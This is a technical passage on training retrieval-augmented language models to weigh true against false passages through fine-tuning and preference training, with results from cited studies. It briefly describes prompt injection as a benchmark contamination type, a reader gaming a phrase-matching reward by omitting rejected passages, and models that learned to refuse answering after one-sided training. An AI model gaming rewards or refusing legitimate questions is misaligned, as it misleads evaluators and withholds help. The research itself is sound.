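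The developer should shuffle the passages so that the model can't learn to expect the true one first. Similarly, if every example has one true passage and one misleading one, the model can learn to pick between two candidate answers without learning that every passage might be wrong.

Yuan and colleagues' results show this weakness. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on RAG-Bench questions, always including a true passage. The trained model then correctly answered 25.2 percent of a set of questions without passages, but only 16.2 percent when given five passages that lacked the right answer. Before training, the figures were 21.1 and 12.4 percent. Training improved accuracy in both conditions, but unhelpful passages still lowered it by about nine points. Adding training examples in which no passage is true would address this directly.

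*Resisting Contextual Interference* trained reader models on such examples, using ConFiQA contexts that were either true or false, and varied the proportion of true to false. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on multi-step questions after training with the reinforcement-learning method the paper introduced.

| False contexts in training | Accuracy with a true context | Accuracy with a false context |
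|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.7 | 13.5 |
| 1 percent | 72.1 | 17.3 |
| 25 percent | 73.8 | 29.3 |
| 50 percent | 75.1 | 43.9 |

The study interprets the improvement when only 1 percent of contexts were false as a sign that the model learned when to distrust a context, not just how often contexts are false. That seems too strong, because resistance to false contexts depended heavily on their proportion. The improvement was under 4 points at 1 percent false contexts and over 30 points at 50 percent.

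More surprisingly, accuracy with true contexts did not fall as the proportion of false ones rose. This is encouraging because the model did not know most of these facts beforehand and had to rely on the contexts to answer correctly. However, the test and training contexts came from the same source, so a model that recognizes ConFiQA's swaps could reject the false contexts without rejecting more of the true ones. On text without such traces, the same training might make the model reject too many true contexts.

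### True passages that contradict memory

With the closed-book results, the developer can sort single-passage examples into four groups.

| Reader's memory | Passage | Desired response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | True | The answer both support | Opera House, passage gives 1973 |
| Right | False | The answer from memory | Opera House, passage gives 1969 |
| Wrong | True | The answer in the passage | Footbridge, passage gives the right year |
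| Wrong | False | No firm answer | Footbridge, passage gives a wrong year |

Training only on questions that the reader already answers correctly teaches it to rely on its own memory. A reader that ignores every passage and answers from memory gets all of these questions right, so rewarding right answers doesn't favor a more careful rule. Such a dataset does make the results easy to interpret, because any wrong answer must be caused by the passage.

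Let *m* be the share of questions on which memory is right and *t* the share of passages that are true, and suppose the two are unrelated. A reader that always uses memory has accuracy *m*, and one that always follows the passage has accuracy *t*. A reader that always picks whichever of the two is right has accuracy

$$m + (1-m)\,t$$

If *m*, the reader's accuracy from memory alone, is 1, perfect selection between memory and the passage can't improve on it. If *m* is 0.32, roughly what Qwen2.5-7B scored on ConFiQA's single-fact questions, and half the passages are true, memory alone gives 32 percent, the passage alone gives 50 percent, and perfect selection gives 66 percent. The reader therefore gains from judging passages only when *m* is below 1. A more capable reader would know more of ConFiQA's popular facts, so its *m* would be closer to 1 and the dataset would be less suitable for training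 it.

Yuan and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B, without further training, to write down what it remembered about a question before reading the passages. Compared with answering directly, this raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 31.1 to 41.9 percent when the model saw ten passages, including noise and false ones, but lowered it from 60.5 to 53.0 percent when the model saw only the true passage. A dataset without true passages that contradict the model's memory would have shown only the improvement.

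Passages that the reader model cannot check against its memory are easy to find for obscure facts and for events after its training. If the passage is false and the model's memory is also wrong, the target should be a statement that the answer is uncertain. Using the correct answer as the target would train the model to state things it has no basis for.

The proportion of false passages can vary by question. A high proportion does little harm when the reader can already answer correctly. For questions like the footbridge one, where the reader can learn little more than a base rate, the proportion should be close to that expected in use.

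### Filtering and auditing the result

Before training, the developer checks that each false passage supports a wrong answer. A rewrite that says the Opera House opened in 1969, "four years ahead of its official opening in 1973", fails this check because it also gives the correct year. The developer also removes duplicate questions and anything that appears in the test set.

Examples can also contradict one another. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) examined part of ConFiQA in which each false context changes one link in a chain of facts. Of the 1,000 contexts in an evaluation set, at most 356 false examples could be kept without giving some subject two values for the same relation. These contradictions hardly matter if every question has its own passages, but if a developer puts all the passages into one searchable collection, a search about Bobby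 Moore may return a false passage written for a different question.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced SelectBench in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption*. Before building it, they tested Qwen3.5-4B on three kinds of poor text, with 100 examples of each. The model handled every example of outdated or badly formatted text, but only 30 percent of those with safety problems. A pilot like this shows where training examples are most needed.

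SelectBench has 1,300 training items, based on questions from three existing collections whose answers combine several facts. Each item keeps the evidence for the right answer and adds contaminated text. There are six kinds of contamination, illustrated here with the Opera House:

- a summary that looks like an answer but is wrong, such as "In short, it opened in 1959"
- a wrong entity that resembles the right one, such as another Sydney venue with its own opening date
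- outdated or misleading information, such as a 1960s article giving a planned opening date
- bad advice about which evidence to use, such as an instruction to believe only the tourism office
- text that encourages the reader to refuse to answer
- a prompt injection, meaning a command hidden in the retrieved text, such as an order to print a certain word

Chen and colleagues rejected 646 other candidates. Of these, 377 shared evidence with the test set, 156 failed a review of their evidence or labels, 58 repeated a training question, and 55 had other problems. Removing only duplicate questions can miss shared evidence, because two different questions can rest on the same paragraph. A reader that saw the paragraph labeled as trustworthy in training could have memorized it before the test.

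Reviewers looked at every remaining item and gave 1,105 of them a second review. A final automated search found no near-duplicates. It compared the three-word sequences in each pair of texts and flagged pairs with an overlap of at least 0.9, so it would have missed a paraphrase.

Even so, an audit after training found a serious fault in the 325 test items. The program that assembled them could insert a sentence that did not support the answer and treat it as trusted evidence. In the running example, this would be like labeling the passage about Utzon's competition win as the evidence for 1973. Correcting the fault changed the trusted evidence in 233 items, or 72 percent of the test.

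When the evidence is faulty, the score partly measures memory, because a model that has memorized the answer can succeed without using the passages, while one that searches them carefully may find no support. Testing a model with only the trusted evidence would probably have revealed the problem, because on many items it would have done little better than without any passages.

Chen and colleagues discarded the old scores and repeated the evaluation on the corrected items. They left the training items unchanged and do not report whether those had the same fault. The 156 rejections show that reviewers examined the evidence in the training candidates, which makes a fault on that scale less likely. Any remaining faulty items would have rewarded answers without evidence, encouraging the reader to rely on memory.

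The labels also need an audit. Each SelectBench item lists phrases from the contaminated text that the reader must not adopt, and an automatic check searches the whole response for them, including the reasoning. The check allows a phrase if a negation appears in the four words before it, or if a word such as "wrong" or "false" appears soon after it. A reader that wrote "Passage 2 gives 1959, which is when construction began, so the answer is 1973" would probably fail, even though it rejected the false date for a good reason.

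The untrained Qwen3.5-4B answered 276 of the 325 corrected test items correctly, but 203 of those responses also contained a listed phrase. Some may have endorsed the false claim and others may only have discussed it, but the automatic count does not distinguish between them. This problem also affects training. Chen and colleagues trained two versions, with modest gains that could be due to chance, and one of them used the same phrase matching as its reward. A reader rewarded this way could improve its score by no longer mentioning the passages it rejects.

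## Supervised fine-tuning on mixed contexts

The simplest way to use such data is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model further on inputs paired with desired outputs. The input is a question with its true and false passages, and the target is the correct answer. In the Opera House example, the model sees the question and the four passages, and the target is "1973". Ordinary training gives models little practice at answering from conflicting passages. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy in language models, points out that models often don't see several documents at once during training, let alone several on the same subject.

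A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training raises the probabilities of the target's tokens by reducing a quantity called the loss, which Fang and colleagues write as

$$L = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the passages and question, $y$ is the target, $|y|$ is its length in tokens, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. If "1973" were one token, the loss would be 1.61 if the reader assigned it a probability of 0.2, and 0.11 at a probability of 0.9.

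### What the loss rewards

The formula doesn't account for how the reader reached its answer. A reader that gives 1973 a probability of 0.9 has the same loss whether it compared the passages, already knew the date, or memorized the answer earlier in training. Memorizing is an easy shortcut because it works on every training question, whatever the passages say. Fang and colleagues trained their reader on the same 4,500 questions twice, so it had already seen every answer by the second pass.

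The loss also determines what the reader learns when it cannot tell true passages from false ones. Take questions like the footbridge one, with a single passage that is true with probability $r$. Suppose the target is the passage's year when the passage is true and a fixed statement of uncertainty when it is false. If the reader gives the year a probability of $p$ and the statement $1-p$, and each counts as one token, the average loss is

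$$-r\log p-(1-r)\log(1-p)$$

The expected loss is lowest when $p=r$, so the reader's probabilities come to match the base rate in the training data. But a system that outputs the most probable answer will accept every unfamiliar fact if $r$ was 0.6 in training and none if it was 0.4, so a modest change in the mixture can reverse its behavior.

### Training on irrelevant passages

Early work on mixed contexts dealt with noise. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on questions paired with retrieved passages. Each passage had an equal chance of being the top search result, a low-ranked result, or the top result for a different question. Training used only 1,000 examples from Natural Questions and about 1,500 from each of two multi-step question datasets.

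The reader fine-tuned on mixed passages scored 2.4 to 2.7 points higher on average than one fine-tuned without passages, when both received passages at test time. Its advantage over a reader trained only on top results was 3.2 points with random passages, but only 0.2 with top results and 0.4 with low-ranked ones, so the mixture helped mainly when the passage was clearly irrelevant. With random passages, which can't be expected to help, it did about as well as a reader trained and tested without passages.

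Fine-tuning also helped more than a larger model did. Given the top Google result, the fine-tuned 13B model answered 45.7 percent of Natural Questions correctly, compared with at most 42.4 percent for the prompted Llama-2-70B, even though the larger model was better at answering without retrieval.

Yoran and colleagues dropped single-step questions that GPT-3 got wrong, to avoid training their model to make up answers it could not have known. They acknowledge that some remaining answers may have been in neither the passage nor the model's memory. On such examples, the model can reduce the loss only by guessing or memorizing.

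### Training on the most harmful passage

Fang and colleagues added false passages and a way of choosing among kinds of bad text during training. Their method, Retrieval-augmented Adaptive Adversarial Training (RAAT), starts with four versions of each question. One has only a true passage. The others add an irrelevant passage, a related passage without the answer, or a false passage made by swapping the answer. At each step, the method computes the loss on all four versions and trains on the largest, with a penalty for the spread between the largest and smallest:

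$$L_{\text{ada}} = L_{\max} + 0.1\,(L_{\max}-L_{\min})^2$$

If the four losses are 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.4, the result is 1.4 + 0.1 × 1.2², or about 1.54. The penalty discourages the reader from learning to handle one kind of noise well and another badly. But the spread also shrinks if the smallest loss rises, so the penalty slightly rewards doing worse on the easiest version. This did no visible harm in practice, as accuracy with only a true passage was 83.1 percent with the penalty and 83.0 percent without it.

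The table shows the percentage of test inputs for which LLaMA-2 7B gave exactly the reference answer after different kinds of training. Every test input includes a true passage.

| Training | True passage only | Irrelevant passage added | Related passage added | False passage added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 42.9 | 39.7 | 38.4 |
| True passages only | 74.0 | 72.7 | 66.3 | 65.4 |
| Yoran and colleagues' mixture | 73.8 | 73.0 | 68.3 | 68.4 |
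| All four versions of each question | 80.2 | 81.2 | 78.3 | 79.2 |
| RAAT | 83.1 | 82.7 | 81.0 | 82.1 |

Training on true passages alone raised accuracy with a false passage from 38.4 to 65.4 percent, so most of the improvement did not come from learning about false passages. It probably came in part from learning to give short answers in the expected form. The drop in accuracy caused by a false passage is a better measure of robustness. That drop was 13.4 points without training, 8.6 after training on true passages, and 5.4 after training on Yoran and colleagues' mixture, which has no deliberately false passages. It was only 0.9 points after training on all four versions and 1.0 with RAAT. Including false passages in training therefore gave about the same protection against them as RAAT, and RAAT's average advantage of 2.5 points is a general gain in accuracy.

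Even that protection has been tested only narrowly. Fang and colleagues swapped answers in the same way for training and testing, and they always included the true passage, so the reader never had to recognize that every passage was wrong. Choosing the version with the largest loss could also harm training when examples are mislabeled. In the earlier example where Mark Twain replaces Samuel Clemens, the passage labeled false is actually true, and a high loss would reflect the bad label. RAAT would tend to select that version for training.

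### Adding a second task

RAAT also trains the model, through an added layer, to classify which of the four versions it is reading. Learning to recognize false text is meant to help the model handle it when answering questions. Removing this task lowered average accuracy from 82.2 to 81.7 percent, but with 3,000 test questions, each figure has an uncertainty of about 0.7 points, so the benefit may not be real. The false version is also usually the only one with two competing answers, so the classifier can identify it by detecting a disagreement, without learning which passage is wrong.

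Hong and colleagues set a more demanding task, in which a detector has to judge each passage. Their reader has an encoder, which turns each passage and the question into a set of numbers separately, and a decoder, which writes the answer from all the encodings together. The detector is a single layer that reads each encoding and estimates the probability that someone altered the passage. They trained everything on the sum of three losses:

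$$L = L_{\text{qa}} + L_{\text{bce}} + L_{\text{contra}}$$

The first of the three losses is the usual loss on the answer. The second, binary cross-entropy, penalizes the detector more the less probability it gives to a passage's correct label. The third compares the passages for a question with one another, to stop the more numerous true passages from dominating. Every passage needs a label during training, but the finished reader works without labels.

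On the full Natural Questions test set, with swapped answers in 35 percent of the passages, the detector raised accuracy from 30.6 to 36.4 percent. With no altered passages, accuracy barely changed (63.3 percent without the detector and 63.2 with it). On passages that GPT-4 had rewritten, the average gain was 5.6 points on TriviaQA but only 1.3 points on Natural Questions, or about three of the 256 questions. The small gain on Natural Questions is surprising, given how accurately the detector flagged these passages. The decoder receives encodings influenced by the detector's training but not the detector's predictions, and it may not use the information in those encodings.

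Hong and colleagues then listed the flagged passages in a prompt to the larger GPT-3.5. On the swapped passages, this raised average accuracy from 40.1 to 43.9 percent. Telling GPT-3.5 to find the altered passages itself gave 41.3 percent. GPT-3.5 was poor at finding them. In the test where 35 percent of the passages were GPT-4 rewrites, 38 percent of the passages it flagged were altered, hardly better than picking at random.

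This arrangement is useful for a developer who cannot train the main model, because a small trained detector can flag false passages for it. However, the detector misses many of them, and a model that follows its verdict closely will rely on the ones it misses. When 35 percent of passages were altered by swapping, GPT-3.5 answered 28.6 percent of questions correctly with the passages and the verdict, compared with 36.8 percent without any passages.

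### What mixed training costs

These experiments used models from 2023 or earlier and provide little evidence on whether the trained reader still accepts corrections. Li and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions with one-line claims attributed to a user or a document. These claims are much simpler than retrieved passages.

The experiment compared two training sets of 10,000 examples each. The standard set had questions with no claims. In the mixed set, 30 percent of examples had no claims, 30 percent had only correct claims, 20 percent had only wrong claims, and 20 percent had one correct and one wrong claim. The target was always the correct answer. The table gives results in percent. Its last two columns show how often the model kept a right answer despite a wrong claim and how often it replaced a wrong answer when shown a correct claim.

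| Model and training | Accuracy, no claim | Accuracy, correct claims | Accuracy, wrong claims | Keeps right answer | Accepts correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 66.1 | 96.7 | 10.7 | 18 | 92 |
| Qwen3-8B, standard | 76.1 | 96.7 | 21.4 | 31 | 88 |
| Qwen3-8B, mixed | 74.6 | 89.6 | 51.7 | 67 | 65 |
| Llama-3-8B, none | 54.1 | 93.6 | 16.1 | 25 | 86 |
| Llama-3-8B, standard | 64.0 | 90.4 | 27.3 | 38 | 79 |
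| Llama-3-8B, mixed | 63.5 | 85.8 | 44.3 | 59 | 65 |

Mixed training made Qwen3-8B almost five times as accurate when the claims were wrong. But it also made the model reject about a third of the corrections it needed, compared with 8 percent before. This happened even though the training set had more examples with only correct claims than with only wrong ones.

Li and colleagues classify both mixed models as selective because their last two measures each exceed 50 percent. Adding the two measures gives a stricter test. A model that follows helpful and harmful claims at the same rate totals about 100, whether that rate is zero, 100 percent or anything between. Qwen3-8B's total rose from 110 to 132 and Llama-3-8B's from 111 to 124. Both models improved at telling helpful claims from harmful ones, but much of the change in their behavior was a general shift toward ignoring claims. A model can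 also raise its total by keeping its high-confidence answers, without assessing the claim.

### Learning during training which sources were reliable

Fine-tuning could also teach a model which sources to believe. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested a version where the source affects how much the model learns from a statement.

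They gave famous people random aliases, and wrote definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Here "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag standing for a source. The experiment had two stages:

1. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions together with questions and answers about the aliases. Under one tag, the answers always fit the person named in the definition. Under a second tag, they never did.
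2. They fine-tuned the model further on definitions of new aliases, with both tags but no questions. All of these definitions were correct.

Afterward, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. The tags were random strings, so the model could only have learned their meaning in the first stage. The effect became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters, and it grew with model size and with how dependably the tag indicated accuracy.

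When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a third tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, and the order reversed when they combined the two stages. The result leaves open whether the model learned to favor one source or mainly to discount the other. They also lack a firm explanation for the main effect. The first stage may change the weights so that later updates on reliably tagged statements also improve answers to questions about them, or the model may infer that the tags mean roughly "true" and "false". Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, found a related ability in GPT-4o, which, after training on descriptions of invented chatbots, could name one of them from examples of that chatbot's replies.

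Judging a retrieved passage is a different task, because the passage is in the input and the model's weights don't change when it processes it. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put the definitions in the prompt, the model used them to answer, but the learning effect did not appear. Their result is therefore better evidence of which documents a model will absorb in later training than of which passages it will treat as true. The effect also requires a source with a history in the training data, which a website that first appears in a search doesn't have.

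Stating a source's reliability in the prompt doesn't consistently fill that gap. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave a Gemma and a Qwen model multiple-choice questions with advice from a predictor whose accuracy was stated in the prompt. Both models moved substantially toward the advice when the stated accuracy was 25 percent, which is chance with four options, and even when it was 0 percent, which should rule out the suggested answer.

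A developer whose system always searches the same sites could include each site's name in the fine-tuning passages, so that the model learns how often each site was right. *The SMeL Test* describes earlier models trained with web domains or document identifiers as small proofs of concept, but calls the approach promising for more capable models. The data from Fang and colleagues and from Yoran and colleagues could not teach this, because all their passages came from Wikipedia. Learned reputations also become misleading if a site's quality changes. In the second stage of the tag experiment, the previously unreliable source was accurate, but the model still learned less from it.

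### Choosing an adapter and a target

An adapter is a small set of added weights that a developer trains while leaving the original model unchanged. In a common design called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the update to each large matrix is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 adapter trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4 percent. Li and colleagues used rank 8 and finished training in about two hours. Their models' scores on two general benchmarks changed little, by between −0.9 and +2.1 points. Yoran and colleagues also trained a small share of the weights, which took no more than a few hours per model.

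*TRACE* (2025), a system that scores the reliability of web articles, instead trained all the weights of a one-billion-parameter model. This is practical at that size and may suit a model with a single job. An adapter is a better starting point for a general-purpose reader model, because the developer can switch it off for tasks without retrieval and can train several versions on different mixtures with little compute.

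The target can be the answer alone or an explanation followed by the answer. For the Opera House, an explanation might be "Passages 2 and 4 give 1959, but passage 1 describes fourteen years of work before a 1973 opening, so the answer is 1973." This trains the reader to write out the comparison and lets a developer see which passages it rejected. But because the loss is averaged over all tokens, a 2-token answer after a 38-token explanation gets only 5 percent of the weight, and the reader can lower most of the loss by imitating the style of the explanations. Giving the answer tokens more weight corrects this.

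Explanations also need checking. Yoran and colleagues had GPT-3 write intermediate steps for their yes-or-no questions, sampled five versions for each, and kept one only if all five reached the correct answer. Of the 50 they inspected, about 90 percent were correct. When the data include passages labeled as false, the developer can also check that the explanation rejects the right one. An explanation should rely only on the passages and on facts the reader gave in its closed-book answers, because training on explanations that cite other facts teaches the reader to invent reasons.

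### Signs of overfitting

A reader that has memorized its training questions will answer them correctly without passages. The developer should therefore repeat the closed-book test after training, on both the training questions and new ones. If accuracy jumps only on the training questions, the reader has memorized the answers, and the developer should use fewer passes over the data or more questions. Another sign of memorization is a loss that rises on new questions while the training loss keeps falling.

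Memorization of sources is harder to notice, because the reader can still do well on new questions from familiar sites. To guard against this, *TRACE* assigns 80 percent of its sources, with all their articles, to training and divides the rest between validation and testing, so no test article comes from a site seen in training. The same split works for a reader whose passages carry site names.

Some of the apparent gain from training on mixed contexts comes from training on the task itself. Standard training without any claims raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy under wrong claims from 10.7 to 21.4 percent. A model trained on mixed contexts should therefore be compared with the same model fine-tuned on the same questions without the false passages. Compared with that baseline, mixed training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 30 points under wrong claims and lowered it by 7 points under correct ones.

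## Preference training on matched contexts

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a correct answer and lowers the probability of incorrect answers only as a side effect. Preference training takes a better and a worse response to the same prompt and widens the gap between their probabilities. For a reader model, the worse response can be an answer it gave when a false passage misled it.

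The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced. Earlier methods trained a separate model to score responses, then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores. DPO learns from the pairs directly, with this loss:

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\rho_w-\beta\log\rho_l\right)$$

Here $\rho_w$ is the probability that the model being trained gives the preferred response, divided by the probability that a frozen copy from before training gives it. The same ratio for the rejected response is $\rho_l$. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how far the model moves from the copy.

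*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a short derivation of the expression in the brackets. Suppose each response has a reward $r$, and the model should earn high rewards while staying close to the frozen copy. The best such model multiplies the frozen copy's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for $r$ gives $\beta\log\rho$ plus a constant, where $\rho$ is the new model's probability divided by the frozen copy's. The constant is the same for every response to a given prompt, so subtracting one reward from the other cancels it and leaves the expression in the brackets.

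Suppose that, given the Opera House passages, the frozen copy assigns a probability of 0.2 to 1973 and 0.6 to 1959. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Later the trained model assigns 0.5 to 1973 and 0.3 to 1959. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the bracketed term is 0.1 × (log 2.5 − log 0.5), or 0.16, and the loss falls to 0.62.

The loss would also be 0.62 if 1973 had fallen to 0.1 and 1959 to 0.06, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the two changes. The remaining 0.84 of the probability would then go to other answers, and the reader would be worse than before. Some methods below guard against this by adding the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred response, or by fine-tuning on the preferred responses first.

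### One pair under four prompts

Sun and colleagues, who built the MIST benchmark, used DPO in a method called SCOPE (Selective Context Preference Optimization). They left the loss alone and changed the pairs:

1. They prepared 5,000 questions, none of them in MIST, each in MIST's four versions: clean, misleading, correct-context and irrelevant-context.
2. They ran the untrained model on the clean and misleading versions, looking for questions that it answered correctly alone and wrongly when misled.
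3. For each such question, they took the model's full response to the clean version as the preferred one and its full response to the misleading version as the rejected one.
4. They placed that same pair under all four versions of the prompt, and drew a quarter of the training examples from each version.

On a question like the one about pack prices, the preferred response calculates the unit prices and picks the 24-pack, while the rejected response follows the solutions PDF and picks the 3-pack. The model learns to prefer the response that calculates unit prices whether the PDF is absent, wrong, right or blank.

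This produced 1,393 pairs for Qwen3-4B and 2,360 for Llama-3.2-3B. When the model had no usable correct response to the clean version, Sun and colleagues used a private note to elicit one, then left the note out of the training prompt. They did this for 82 of Qwen3-4B's pairs and 887 of Llama's. More than a third of Llama's pairs may therefore have taught it to solve questions it had been getting wrong rather than to resist a hint.

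SCOPE was compared with three other training methods. Supervised fine-tuning used the same four prompts and preferred responses, but not the rejected ones. Misleading-only DPO used only the pairs under the misleading prompt. On-policy self-distillation trained the model on its own current responses with diagnostic feedback. The results are in percent.

| Model and training | Clean | Misleading | Correct context | Irrelevant context | SC2W |
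|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 94.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 | 92.6 | 35.0 |
| Supervised | 93.4 | 81.0 | 96.7 | 92.8 | 17.4 |
| Misleading-only DPO | 91.7 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 92.5 | 19.1 |
| Self-distillation | 93.2 | 80.3 | 95.9 | 91.2 | 20.1 |
| SCOPE | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 | 94.3 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, none | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 69.3 | 31.5 |
| Supervised | 67.5 | 61.7 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 20.4 |
| Misleading-only DPO | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 70.6 | 23.3 |
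| Self-distillation | 63.0 | 51.7 | 73.7 | 63.7 | 34.1 |
| SCOPE | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 71.6 | 20.6 |

SCOPE cut Qwen3-4B's flips roughly in half and Llama's by about a third, and accuracy did not fall in any of the other three conditions. It beat the prompt warning on every measure, though only slightly on resistance, because the warning had already achieved most of the reduction in flips. Its main gain over the warning was two or three points of accuracy on clean questions and on those with correct context.

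Supervised training resisted misleading text about as well as SCOPE did. On Llama, however, it lowered accuracy with correct context by 5 points, even though its training mixture was balanced and a quarter of the examples contained correct context. The rejected responses seem to have helped prevent this loss, perhaps because DPO measures every change against the frozen copy and ordinary fine-tuning does not.

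### The collapse under one-sided training

After misleading-only DPO, Llama answered 70.9 percent of questions correctly with no hint but only 56.4 percent with a correct hint. A model that had learned to ignore hints would have scored about 71 percent in both cases, so Llama was apparently avoiding whatever answer the hint named. That rule fits every misleading-only training pair, because the rejected response always agrees with the hint.

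Qwen3-4B did not collapse in this way, and correct hints still raised its accuracy by 3.7 points after the same training. The comparison is also confounded because every run lasted 300 steps, so the misleading-only models trained on about four times as many misleading prompts as the SCOPE models. A 75-step misleading-only run would show how much of Llama's collapse came from the missing controls and how much from overtraining.

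Sun and colleagues also removed parts of SCOPE one at a time, on Qwen3-4B only.

| Pairs used | Clean | Misleading | Correct context | SC2W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four conditions | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 | 16.3 |
| No correct-context pairs | 93.1 | 79.7 | 96.6 | 15.7 |
| No irrelevant-context pairs | 93.8 | 79.6 | 96.9 | 16.6 |
| No clean pairs | 93.4 | 79.1 | 97.1 | 17.0 |
| Unmatched and random pairs | 92.4 | 72.7 | 97.7 | 23.6 |

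Removing the matching has the largest effect, raising SC2W by 7 points. The three control conditions look almost interchangeable, since dropping any one of them worsens results by one or two points in every condition, including those still in the training data. For example, dropping the correct-context pairs hurt clean accuracy more than accuracy with correct context. These results would be more useful for Llama, the model that collapsed without controls.

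Differences this small are hard to interpret because each result comes from a single training run. The uncertainties Sun and colleagues report reflect the choice of test questions, not how much a second run would differ, and they are only approximate for the competing methods. SCOPE's one-point lead over supervised training in SC2W may well be due to variation between runs, but the halving of Qwen3-4B's flips is too large to be explained that way.

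### What the pairs never require

SCOPE's controls penalize a model that steers away from the hint but not one that ignores it, so they only partly support Sun and colleagues' claim that the controls penalize a model that distrusts all context. Steering away makes the preferred response less likely when the hint is correct. But the preferred response is the same under all four prompts, so a model that gave added text no weight could keep lowering the loss by widening the gap between the two responses.

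The results suggest that SCOPE did not push the models that far. A correct hint reduced Llama's errors by 30 percent before training (from 305 to 215 per 1,000 questions), by 29 percent after SCOPE (from 280 to 200), and by only 18 percent after supervised training. So the SCOPE model used correct hints about as much as before while following far fewer wrong ones, which is a kind of selective trust. It probably compares each hint with its own working.

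That skill requires some working to check against. MIST requires every question to be answerable without added context. The footbridge question could not enter SCOPE's training set in the normal way, because the model has no correct response to the clean version. Adding it through the private note would do harm, because the preferred response would give the right year even under the clean prompt, and the model would learn to state a year it has no basis for. SCOPE therefore trains on questions where retrieval is least necessary, and neither the training nor the test requires the model to learn a fact from a passage.

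Teaching that requires the preferred response to change with the prompt. In the footbridge example, the preferred response would give the passage's year if the passage were true, and would admit that the model doesn't know if the prompt were the clean one.

### Pairs that favor the passage

Bi and colleagues built ConFiQA for Context-DPO, a method in which the preferred response always follows the false passage and the rejected response gives the true answer. Context-DPO raised the rate at which Qwen2-7B followed the false passage on single-fact questions from 24.0 percent to 74.3 percent. It uses the same loss as SCOPE but gets nearly the opposite result, so the choice of pairs determines what a model learns from DPO. Supervised training on the same preferred responses reached only 24.8 percent. Supervised training did well on MIST, so this low figure may reflect the training settings more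 than a general weakness.

*KnowPO* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes passages by relevance. The preferred response follows a passage that answers the question, whether or not the passage is true, and relies on the model's memory when all the passages are irrelevant. This doesn't teach a model to reject misleading passages, but two of the study's findings about preference pairs apply more widely.

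When more of the opposing pairs favored the passage, the model followed relevant passages more and resisted irrelevant ones less, and the reverse also held. The researchers settled on equal numbers of each kind. Response length also mattered. In their first version, the preferred responses tended to be longer, and the model learned to give long answers from memory. Baichuan2-7B followed relevant passages 54.5 percent of the time with uneven lengths and 80.6 percent after the researchers evened them out. SCOPE's matching doesn't prevent this problem, because a preferred response that is longer under one prompt is longer under all four.

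### Pairs that favor whichever side is right

In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) chose the preferred response according to whether the model's own answer or the passage was correct. When Llama-3-8B's own answer was wrong, they gave it a true passage. They produced the preferred response by asking it to explain why the passage was right, and the rejected response by telling it falsely that the passage was wrong and asking it to defend its own answer. When its own answer was right, they gave it a false passage and preferred the response that defended its answer over the one that defended the passage. This training therefore requires the model to adopt facts it got wrong.

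The model's score was its average accuracy with true and with false passages across six sets of questions. Llama-3-8B scored 53.5 percent when prompted to weigh its own answer against the passage, and DPO raised that to 62.4. On TriviaQA, DPO raised accuracy with false passages from 34.0 to 61.0 percent, while accuracy with true ones fell slightly, from 86.7 to 85.3. A fixed rule achieved much of the overall gain without any training, scoring 58.7 percent. It kept the model's own answer when the model's confidence was above a threshold and otherwise used the passage's answer.

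Asking a model to weigh a passage against its memory can lower accuracy when the passage is true. On FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time, Llama-3-8B answered only 32.7 percent correctly from memory. It got 91.3 percent right when told just to use a true passage. Accuracy fell to 66.0 percent when it was asked to weigh the passage against its memory, and DPO raised it only to 70.0 percent.

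In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal ran a similar test with conversations instead of passages. They had two models discuss trivia questions and preferred replies that led to more right answers later in the discussion, so some preference pairs rewarded keeping an answer and others rewarded changing it. Half the test questions required the model to keep a right answer, and half to abandon a wrong one. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs.

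| Training | Keeps a right answer | Accepts a correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 59.2 |
| Only pairs that reward resisting | 54.7 | 19.4 |
| Balanced pairs | 61.7 | 60.2 |

Balanced training more than doubled resistance without reducing acceptance. This is better evidence of selective trust than MIST provides, because half the questions needed a correction. Repeated runs also confirmed the danger of one-sided pairs, though results sometimes varied widely between runs. After resist-only training, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on trivia questions before any challenge averaged 43.9 percent with a standard deviation of 27.8, because in some runs the model had learned to refuse to answer.

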